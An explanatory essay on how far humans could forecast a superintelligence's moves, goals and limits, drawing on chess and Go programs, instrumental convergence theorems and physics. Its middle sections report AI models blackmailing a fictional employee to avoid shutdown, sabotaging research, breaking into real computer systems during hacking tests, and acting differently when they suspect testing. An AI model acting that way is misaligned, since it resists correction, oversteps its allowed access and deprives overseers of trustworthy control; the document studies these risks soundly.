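Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so McGrath and colleagues also looked inside the network. AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 main layers, each of which represents the board as 16,384 numbers. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and scored each one on ideas that chess players use, such as king safety or whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They then tried to recover those scores with a weighted sum of a layer's numbers. For comparison, they tried to do the same from the raw board, and to predict random scores.

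Many of the human ideas could be recovered from AlphaZero. By the tenth layer, the weighted sum accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces also ended up close to those that beginners learn from books. A few ideas, mostly about pawns, could hardly be recovered.

This shows that the information was present, but not that AlphaZero used it to choose moves, as the researchers acknowledged. The method also has a limitation that matters for forecasting, because it can only find ideas that somebody has already defined. A network that also had many ideas no human has ever had could get the same result.

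Kramnik's part in the study is better evidence that experts can understand the program's play. He received samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero and described how the versions differed before he saw the measurements. He noticed, for example, that the earliest version misjudged the value of the pieces, and that later ones were better at telling which attacks would succeed. His description fitted the order in which the researchers found the corresponding ideas emerging in the network. But the most advanced version he saw had completed only about an eighth of its training.

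### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that the earlier study could not have found. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for patterns in the network's internal activations that were stronger in the preferred line. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To be kept, a candidate had to both help another AI system learn to play similar positions from examples of it and contain something more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

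In one example, White's queen and rook are ready to attack an exposed king. Most players would take a pawn with the rook and press the attack. AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which gives Black time to recover. Yet this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including world champions, then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and tried again with new positions. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before. Their comments also suggested they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues report that the new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual principles of chess. They suspect that human players learn early which ideas belong to which kinds of position and stop considering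 the others.

If that is right, the grandmasters had missed these concepts but were able to understand them. The evidence is thin, however. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or improved through practice or luck with the second set of positions. The researchers also discarded every concept they could not teach to another AI system, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge cannot be taught.

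In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a less reassuring result from a different program, a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. By the fifteenth of its 18 layers, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They concluded that the network's processing becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

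McGrath and colleagues had also seen some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers, and suggested a more ordinary explanation. The network might use these concepts for intermediate steps and then discard them, just as someone adding up a bill no longer needs the price of each item once they have the total. The program that Lomasov and colleagues studied also plays much worse when the pieces start in shuffled positions, so it may rely on memorized patterns more than AlphaZero does.

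### Playing without a queen

The claim about the missing queen comes from a calculation based on Elo ratings. AlphaZero's rating is about 3500. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess programs for decades, estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. If a queen is worth about ten pawns, playing without one should lower AlphaZero's rating by 2,000 points to about 1500, the level of a casual club player. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then score about 99.7% against it.

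Ordinary chess programs play badly when they start with fewer pieces than their opponent, partly because they calculate as if the opponent will reply perfectly. A program that is a queen down then has little basis for ranking its moves, since they all lose. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, addressed this with a setting called contempt, which makes the program calculate as if its opponent were weaker. It can then choose moves that are objectively no better but are harder for a human to answer. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, credits this setting with making possible a March 2024 match in which Leela started without a knight against Navara, a Czech grandmaster.

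The developers also released a version that plays without its queen. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* describes it as one of two new versions meant to challenge lower-rated players. It soon improved enough to challenge much stronger players. Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that in early 2025 Levy Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster), beat it by only 3 to 2 in games with five minutes a side plus three seconds a move. By December, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human needed to be almost as strong as an international master to break even against it in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

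International masters are typically rated about 2400, so the calculation was off by about 900 points for blitz. A grandmaster rated 2500 could expect to score about 64% against the queenless Leela, a clear but far from crushing advantage.

The results are more lopsided when Leela gives up less material. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, drew a match of one-minute games against Leela when it played without a queen. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura lost by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela gave up a rook, and by 14 to 2 when it gave up only a knight. In 2026 the Leela project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine international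 masters failed. Jeffery Xiong, rated above 2700 at blitz, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14.

Humans do much better when they have time to think. At an event organized from Jerusalem in November 2025, the human players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played without a rook at blitz speed, handling up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. The humans' average rating was 2166, and Leela performed like a player rated 2321. Leela had performed at 2909 when it played blitz without a rook against players in the world's top 50. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela without a rook is an even match for a player rated about 2400.

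The rule of 200 points per pawn gives a result close to that last figure. A rook is worth about five pawns, so by that rule a program rated 3500 would play at about 2500 without one. Kaufman also thinks that starting without a queen is about twice as bad as starting without a rook. A grandmaster with hours to think would therefore almost certainly beat Leela playing without its queen, as the original argument predicted. The argument was also right more broadly that some material disadvantages are too large for any amount of skill to overcome.

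The value of a queen depends on the speed of the game and on how well the stronger player exploits the weaker one's mistakes, but the argument assumed it was fixed. In Jerusalem, Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. Everyone who beat it from a rook ahead had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players who reached 90% or more still lost. The winners generally simplified the position until their extra material was decisive. People who controlled most of the world's money and factories when a superintelligence appeared would also begin with a large material advantage. The odds games suggest that this advantage would be worth less if they had to act quickly in situations too complicated for them to follow.

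The odds games also show how hard it is to predict how large a handicap skill can overcome, even in chess, which has exact ratings and millions of recorded games. Kaufman wrote in 2025 that nobody had imagined such results when the Leela odds project began two years earlier. Players corrected their estimates by playing the odds versions of Leela, which had completed more than a million games by then. Humans would not get that many chances to correct their estimates of a superintelligence before the results mattered.

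### Go after AlphaGo

People who reject the argument from AlphaZero say that Go supports a different conclusion. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Most professionals had expected Lee to win. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game startled Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee said afterwards that the program "made me question human creativity" and that he had begun to wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

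*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. It uses KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

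Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, a move that departed from known sequences lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1 points.

Copying can't explain all of this improvement, so the professionals seem to have learned principles they could apply themselves. They improved even in moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from it. They also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before by move 21. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the programs caused the change, but the timing after such a long flat period makes other explanations hard to believe. Go is therefore evidence that humans can understand a superior player's ideas once they have seen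 them, and that many of those ideas may be new to humans.

The same study gives a rough idea of how well experts could predict a superhuman player's moves if, like Yudkowsky with Kasparov, they named the move that looked best to them. The professionals were trying to choose the best move, and they picked the same one as KataGo about 40% of the time. This part of the game offers about 300 or more points to play, so a random guess would be right less than once in 200 times. Experts using this method would therefore do far better than chance but still be wrong more often than right.

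Even the forecast that a superhuman program will beat a human can be wrong. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. He used a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to search for one. Pelrine slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while drawing its play elsewhere. Most players would have seen the danger, but the program did not respond until too late. A system can apparently be far better than humans in almost every position and still have a weakness that a human can exploit, though in this case people needed a computer's help to find it.

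### Do richer games bring more surprises?

AlphaZero occasionally surprised chess experts, and AlphaGo surprised Go experts more. One explanation is that surprise grows with the number of possible strategies. A superhuman tic-tac-toe player would do nothing unexpected. The real world offers far more options than any board game, so if the pattern extends that far, a superintelligence's methods would probably look very strange.

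The sizes of the games fit this pattern. Tic-tac-toe has a few thousand possible positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts chess at about 10⁴⁷ and shogi, or Japanese chess, at about 10⁷¹. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. According to the textbook, Go is so subtle that no scientist could write good rules of thumb for it, so programs had to learn for themselves. People who cannot explain what makes a move good seem more likely to have missed some good moves.

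Shogi, a larger game than chess, gives some further evidence. AlphaZero used the same method for both games. It won 90 of 100 shogi games against the leading program, losing eight and drawing two, while in chess it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. The existing experts, here programs with features designed by humans, seem to have left more room for improvement in shogi. But draws are rare in shogi and common in chess, which makes any difference in strength look smaller in chess.

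The number of positions cannot be the whole explanation, however. Suppose chess players could also write a number from one to a million on a slip of paper before every move, with no effect on the game. There would be vastly more possible games but no new strategies. The important quantity is the number of good strategies people have overlooked, which nobody can count in advance.

Superhuman programs also arrived more suddenly in Go than in chess. Chess players had been losing to computers for about twenty years before AlphaZero and had used them to prepare for games, so its ideas followed many smaller changes. Go professionals could still beat every program in 2014. Some of the shock in Go may therefore have come from meeting two decades' worth of progress at once. Because the change in chess was gradual, the lack of a sudden improvement in human play after AlphaZero is only weak evidence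 that it had little to teach. People might also find superintelligence less strange if it came after many years of gradually improving AI than if it came suddenly.

The real world is larger than Go and has no list of legal moves. Even AlphaGo's move 37 was on Go's list, but people are still discovering some of the real world's rules. Before 1938, no military planner could have listed an atomic bomb among an enemy's options, because nobody knew that uranium atoms could split. In this respect, the real world should be more surprising than Go.

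AlphaZero learned chess under conditions that some other fields lack. According to DeepMind (2018), it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It could learn so fast because chess has exact rules and a computer can play millions of practice games in a day. A superintelligence could practise this way wherever it had an accurate simulation or could check its answers easily, as in mathematics and much of programming. It could not practise fighting a war or running a country's economy millions of times. In those fields it might have to rely more on what humans had already learned, and its early actions might look more familiar to people.

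A superintelligence is therefore likely to surprise people more in some fields than in others. Bicycle makers settled on the diamond-shaped frame in the 1890s, and attempts to replace it since then have mostly failed, so a superintelligence asked for a better bicycle might well produce something people would recognize. Proteins leave much more room for surprise. With 20 kinds of amino acid to choose from, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences for a chain of 100, and only a minute fraction of them have ever occurred in living things.

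## Could humans know what a superintelligence would want?

Chess players know that a chess program's goal is to win, because its programmers built it to do so. A forecaster who did not know a superintelligence's goals would be more like the pig on the farm, which can predict that it will be fed but does not know why. Unlike pigs, which did not make the farmer, people would build or train the first superintelligence, and they would try to choose its motives.

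The online post *Are We Their Chimps?* draws a hopeful conclusion from the animal comparison. It argues that a superintelligence with access to enough human knowledge would see humans as its forerunners, somewhat as humans see chimpanzees, and would therefore protect humans. One commenter replied that people would happily trade the welfare of chimpanzees for things they care about more. The commenter also rejected the comparison itself, because people will build superintelligence and there is little reason to expect its psychology to resemble theirs. Another commenter thought that humans would be more like its gods, and noted that gods have had limited success in getting humans to do what they want. People can shape a superintelligence's motives and still not know what those motives have become.

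### The makers' values

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, Bostrom suggested that forecasters might be able to predict the effects of a superintelligence just by working out what the most influential people were likely to value when it emerged. Its technology would be advanced enough to make the world match its values, and people could influence those values because they would create the superintelligence or perhaps become it themselves.

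Bostrom expected to find fairly few plausible answers to the question of what a superintelligence would want. For each answer, some arrangement of matter contains as much as possible of the thing valued. Once events began to move towards that arrangement, they would continue until they reached it. He called these possible courses "tracks". For example, if the makers valued pleasure above everything else, the matter within reach would gradually become whatever produces the most pleasure.

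Even a forecaster who knew what a superintelligence wanted might not be able to describe the world it would create. Bostrom admitted, for example, that it could be hard to calculate which physical structure would maximize pleasure. Forecasting from a system's values also assumes that one set of values prevails, and that competition between systems does not lead to an outcome none of them wanted.

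This argument's weakest assumption is that the makers get the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would acquire other values only through a serious mistake. He could imagine one that wanted to turn the universe into park benches, but not why anybody would build it. He took the danger more seriously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. If builders can easily end up with a goal that nobody wanted, a forecaster has to consider every goal that a mistake could produce, as well as the few that people might choose.

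### Design, inheritance and shared means

Bostrom's 2012 paper begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a forecaster cannot infer from a system's superintelligence whether it is kind, curious or indifferent to people. Bostrom nonetheless described three ways to predict such a system's motives.

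One way to predict what a superintelligence would want is to learn who will design it and what goal they want it to have. If the designers can build it to reliably pursue that goal, a forecaster can predict its goal before it exists.

If a superintelligence inherited human motives, those could also help people predict what it would want. A detailed computer copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, even after somebody made the copy superintelligent. Bostrom warned that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt those motives. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can behave much like human characters, though they are not copies of brains.

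*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to doubt that this resemblance would last. After a model has learned from text, its developers train it further by rewarding answers that a computer can check. The post describes a model whose written reasoning is usually about as clever as that of a person with an IQ of 160, but sometimes, by chance, as clever as that of a person with an IQ of 200. Rewards for correct answers strengthen whatever produced the better reasoning. Very little human writing shows how a person with an IQ of 200 would think, so the further this training goes, the less the model can rely on what it learned about people. The post predicts that the resulting model would differ from a person with the same quirks who had learned as humans do.

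Bostrom's third method does not require knowing an agent's final goal. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so a forecaster can expect an intelligent agent to pursue them. Bostrom thought this method would work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

### Means that suit almost any goal

This last idea is called instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom agreed with the substance but thought the word "drive" was misleading. People file their tax returns, for example, because not filing would cause trouble and interfere with other things they want, not because they feel a drive to file.

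Bostrom described five things that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue:

- Survival, because an agent that still exists can continue working towards its goal.
- Keeping the same final goal. If somebody changes a machine that wants paperclips into one that wants something else, there will probably be fewer paperclips.
- Better reasoning and more information, which lead to better decisions.
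- Better technology, which gets more out of the same materials and energy.
- Resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.

Not every agent would have reason to preserve its final goals, protect itself or gain knowledge. An agent might deliberately change its final goal so that others could trust it to keep a promise. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much itself. As an example of an animal that stops needing some of its cognitive abilities, Bostrom cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

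Bostrom's boldest forecast was that a very wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence to settle space in all directions. Even if it had no serious rivals and cared only about its home planet, it would have a reason to collect matter from other stars, because it could use the extra computing power to plan better and the extra material to build stronger defences. Even a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking its count. Expansion would take little effort if the superintelligence could build a spacecraft that copied itself, since only one launch would have to succeed.

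He did not think forecasting what a superintelligence would try to get made its behaviour easy to predict. It might gather resources by a method no human had considered, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

The argument also applies only to agents with certain abilities. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI would try to prevent people from switching it off if it knew that it had an off switch and that being switched off would make its goals less likely to be achieved. It would also have to plan backwards from its goals, using knowledge from many subjects. Machine learning systems were far from having these abilities when the entry was written, but by 2025 leading models sometimes used blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down.

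### What the theorems assume

Researchers have also tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. The basic idea is to count the outcomes each choice leaves open. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If its goals are completely unknown, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a reason to stay on in three cases out of four. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes to choose from, that rises to 99% of cases.

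The published theorems are more elaborate and depend on particular assumptions about the agent and its world. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reviews several of them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed a world divided into separate regions, with set rules for how each region changes and how the resources spent at one step produce new resources at the next. Alexander Turner and colleagues assumed an agent that moves forever among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and tries to maximize the total, with later rewards counting for less. A claim about "most" goals is then roughly a claim about most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states.

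Many goals do not fit these models easily. Someone who wants to keep a promise, for example, cares how the present relates to the past, not just about a reward for each moment. Tarsney points out that a theorem with such specific assumptions gives only limited support to Bostrom's claim, which was meant to cover a wide range of goals and situations.

In a draft of his paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what a forecaster could expect of her without knowing what she wants for its own sake. He concludes that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect those desires and to favour choices that leave it with more choices later. He does not find a similar tendency to seek resources or survival, and he does not count power among the goals on which agents would converge. He also thinks that some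 definitions of power make it trivially true that every agent has a use for it, such as defining power as the ability to get whatever you want without giving anything up.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, examined the theorems and concluded that they do not strongly support worries about a catastrophe. Many agents might find some extra power useful without wanting so much that humanity would lose control of its future. The argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that they would want that much, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

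As Tarsney notes, Thorstad and Gallow mainly argue that nobody has yet given a good enough reason to expect a superintelligence to seek power. They did not show that a superintelligence would not seek power.

### When extra options make no difference

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea while assuming less. His agent chooses among finitely many plans, which can lead to finitely many outcomes. It gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability under each plan, and chooses the plan with the highest total. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney picks its values at random, using a method that favours no outcome in advance and rules out only indifference between all the outcomes. On this account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

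He proves that if one path offers everything another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this pattern. An agent that survives can do nothing, which has about the same effect as being destroyed, but it can also do other things. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

Tarsney gets a stronger result for a path that widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. A random agent is almost certain to take such a path and will accept some risk to do so. How much risk it will accept depends on what it already has. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of achieving its only goal. Seizing a country's power stations would raise this to 90%, but a failed attempt would reduce it to zero. The attempt is worthwhile if 0.9 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.6, where p is the probability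 of failure, so the AI would accept any risk below one in three. If it already had a 99% chance and could raise this only to 99.9%, it would refuse any risk above about 0.9%.

Real choices usually involve tradeoffs, so one path seldom offers everything that another does. Tarsney therefore also considers a looser definition, which considers only how wide a choice an agent has, not which outcomes it can bring about. One of his examples shows why this definition fails. An agent can go left, which gives fixed chances of three outcomes, or go right and then choose between two options.

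| Path | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Right, option 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Right, option 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going right offers more power on the looser definition, because option 1 is the same as going left with A and B swapped, and option 2 is extra. But the chance of C is the same in every row, so the agent's decision depends only on whether it prefers A or B. An agent that prefers A goes left. One that prefers B goes right and chooses option 2, but it would have gone right even if option 1 were the only option there. If nobody knows the agent's goals, the two preferences are equally likely. The two paths are then equally likely too, and the extra option does not help a forecaster predict which one the agent will take.

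Tarsney also proves, more generally, that no definition of power that works for random agents can rank every pair of options. In many situations, then, a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's goals cannot use instrumental convergence to predict its choice. He thinks instrumental convergence becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have every option that anyone else had. A superintelligence is more likely to get such a chance than a weaker system, so predictions based on instrumental convergence may be most reliable for the systems that people worry about most.

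However, developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. These proofs treat the goal as random because a forecaster does not know what it will be, so they leave out what developers would know if they could reliably train a system to accept being switched off. Tarsney himself is unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to remove unwanted tendencies.

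### Can developers predict the motives that training produces?

Some of the best evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic, which had to correct a bad tendency in its own models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model given the goal of serving American interests read emails showing that an employee named Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail Kyle often wrote that being shut down would stop them from pursuing their goal.

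Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted this reasoning, but it may have had another source. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. At the time, nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which had not prepared them to act on their own with tools such as email. The researchers think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the bad behaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The models may therefore have learned the behaviour from science fiction. This possibility makes the blackmail weaker evidence that the models had worked out the argument from their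 goals, but it does not refute instrumental convergence, since a model can learn a sound argument from a story.

The researchers first tried the most obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. To their surprise, the average rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%.

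Training that looked quite different from the tests was more successful. In these examples, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice, so Claude has nothing to gain and takes no action itself. Training on them reduced misconduct about as much as the largest set of refusals did, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of bad behaviour. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should think and behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

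Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later rounds of training with rewards.

These results support Bostrom's idea that designers can make a system's motives predictable, because training changed what the models did in situations unlike the training examples. The researchers had expected the constitution documents to help and had explained why beforehand. But they had expected the refusals to help more than they did, and they say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. The experiments used older and smaller models, and the researchers do not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

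A good score on one test could also make a model's motives seem better than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it behaved badly far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents describing the values they were supposed to have. To predict those values, a forecaster who knew every example in the alignment training would still have needed to know what was in the earlier documents.

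A broader assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier successes, because Kutasov and colleagues described the methods that worked best on a particular problem, and also found that training on the problem itself did not carry over well. Developers can sometimes produce a lasting change in a model's motives, but they usually have to test the model to find out whether they have.

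Anthropic also measures Claude's values after training. Its study *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations, because no document could anticipate every value that might come up across millions of them. But some of what drives a model's behaviour may not appear in what it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

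Developers also cannot safely test every situation that matters. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) focuses on situations in which an AI could turn against people and succeed. A loyal system and one waiting for its chance would both behave well whenever rebellion was bound to fail, so developers could not tell them apart by testing them under those conditions. Behaviour in actual use is even harder to predict when models suspect they are being tested, because they may behave differently when they think nobody is checking.

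One can therefore think well of today's models and still be unsure about later ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, but its author remains very worried about future systems.

### Knowing the means without the goal

If instrumental convergence holds, people could make some useful forecasts even if developers cannot find out what a superintelligence ultimately wants. An orangutan that knew only that humans want land could have expected its forest to shrink, even if it did not know what cooking oil was. Humans could similarly expect a superintelligence to compete for electricity, computing power and materials, and to resist attempts to switch it off or change its goal. They could restrict its access to these resources before turning it on, and watch for attempts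 to get more.

Forecasters would learn little about a superintelligence's goal by watching it gather resources. A system that wanted to cure cancer and one that wanted to calculate the digits of pi would both have a use for more computers. Bostrom pointed out that humans are made of useful matter and might be a threat to a superintelligence's plans. But a superintelligence that valued human welfare would also gather resources, and would use them to help people. Whether humans did well or badly would depend on the goal, which the forecasters would not know.

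### Knowing the goal without the means

In the reverse case, people know what a superintelligence wants but not how it will get it. They can then predict much about the result, as with a chess program, but not the side effects. Someone in 1900 who knew that farmers would keep trying to grow more food could have predicted larger harvests. They would have been much less likely to predict that fertilizer washing down the Mississippi would leave part of the Gulf of Mexico with too little oxygen for most fish.

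In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests of their hacking ability. The company had turned off the models' usual safeguards for the tests, and a setup mistake gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to weak security as well as to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers knew what task they had set but could not predict from it which computers the models would break into.

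The narrower a superintelligence's goal, the less forecasters could infer from it about side effects. A superintelligence that wanted only to increase a country's electricity supply would have no reason of its own to avoid poisoning a river. One that cared about everything its makers cared about would avoid it because it would consider a poisoned river a failure. Forecasters could then rule out many harmful methods without being able to name them. But they would need to know that training had given the system all of its makers' values. A system missing just one of those values might pass every test its makers thought of and still do something terrible in a situation where that value mattered.

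## What do the laws of physics settle in advance?

A forecaster can be sure that a superintelligence would need energy, whatever its goals. It would have to obtain that energy and move it to where it was needed, and it would lose some on the way. Known physical laws govern each of these steps. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, Ted Sanders bases his case for forecasting on such laws. He argues that a superintelligence might understand physics better than people do but would very probably not overturn what they have already established.

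Designs that have to work well under the same physical laws also tend to resemble each other. A shark is a fish and a dolphin descends from land mammals, but they have similar shapes because water resists both in the same way. Sanders expects a superintelligence's machines to resemble human ones for the same reason, even if they work much better.

### Power stations and paperclips

Sanders uses the energy industry to show how little freedom its designers have. Energy can come from the sun, directly or through wind, rivers, plants and fossil fuels. It can also come from heat and nuclear fuel in the ground, or from the tides. It then has to travel to users as fuel, electricity or a beam of light. Large pipes and cables usually carry each unit more cheaply than small ones, so an efficient network collects the flow into trunk lines and branches out again near the users, as power grids and roads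 do. Sanders suspects that people would at least have considered whatever a superintelligence built, even fusion plants or superconducting cables.

Physics also limits how well some of these machines can work. Most power stations are heat engines, which take in heat at a high temperature and release part of it at a lower one. The largest share of the heat that any such engine can turn into work is

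1 − T_cold / T_hot

where both temperatures are in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. This is the Carnot limit, after the French engineer who worked out the principle in 1824. If a power station uses steam at 600°C (873 K) and river water at 20°C (293 K), its limit is 1 − 293/873, or about 66%. The best coal-fired stations reach a little under 50%. At those temperatures, a superintelligence could get at most about 40% more electricity from the same coal, however clever its design.

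It could change those temperatures, though. With materials that could survive 1,500°C, the limit would rise to 83%. It could also use fuel cells, which turn chemical energy directly into electricity and so are not heat engines.

Sanders applies the same reasoning to a request for a fusion power station. He expects a superintelligence to start from the known ways of confining hot gas, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to fill the gaps, rather than think for a moment and produce a perfect design. If someone asked it to make more paperclips, he thinks it would repeat much of the advice people have already worked out. It would buy good equipment, choose cheap metals, build large factories near energy and ore, and keep stocks along the delivery routes in case demand jumped.

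The paperclip example is less convincing than the energy one, because known physics may allow a very different kind of factory. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since the 1980s that people could build machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, accepts that such factories would be only slightly bigger than their products and would need much shorter supply chains. A person could then make paperclips at a desk, without a large plant or warehouses. Sanders's advice therefore depends on current metalworking methods as well as the laws of physics.

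### The cost of thinking and the speed of signals

A superintelligence's thinking would also use energy. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

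Present computers use far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts and can do roughly 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would still use more than 200,000 times the minimum. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits of this kind as conceptual yardsticks "far beyond current hardware", and notes that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. The minimum applies only to erasing information, so a computer that kept all its intermediate results could in principle use less than the minimum.

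The speed of light is a more restrictive limit. A signal travelling at 300,000 kilometres a second takes at least 0.067 seconds to cover the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth. A person would barely notice that delay, but to a mind like the one Vinge imagined, which thinks a million times faster than a human, it would feel like 18 and a half hours. A signal to Mars at its closest takes about three minutes, which would feel like nearly six years.

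This supports a forecast that such a mind would either keep its parts close together or let the distant ones make many decisions alone. In a review of the physical limits on very large computers, Sandberg considers communication delays along with memory density, switching speed, heat removal and gravity.

### What theorems rule out

Nielsen, the physicist in the 1998 discussion, thought forecasters could make progress by ruling out possibilities, such as sending signals faster than light. Under Einstein's theory of relativity, anyone who could do this could also send messages into the past. Nobody has any evidence that messages can be sent into the past, so even a dominant AI probably could not send signals faster than light.

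Nielsen's second example was the no-cloning theorem. In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. They did no new experiments and used facts that had been familiar since the 1920s. Nielsen inferred that people could still learn much about the limits of future technology from laws they already had.

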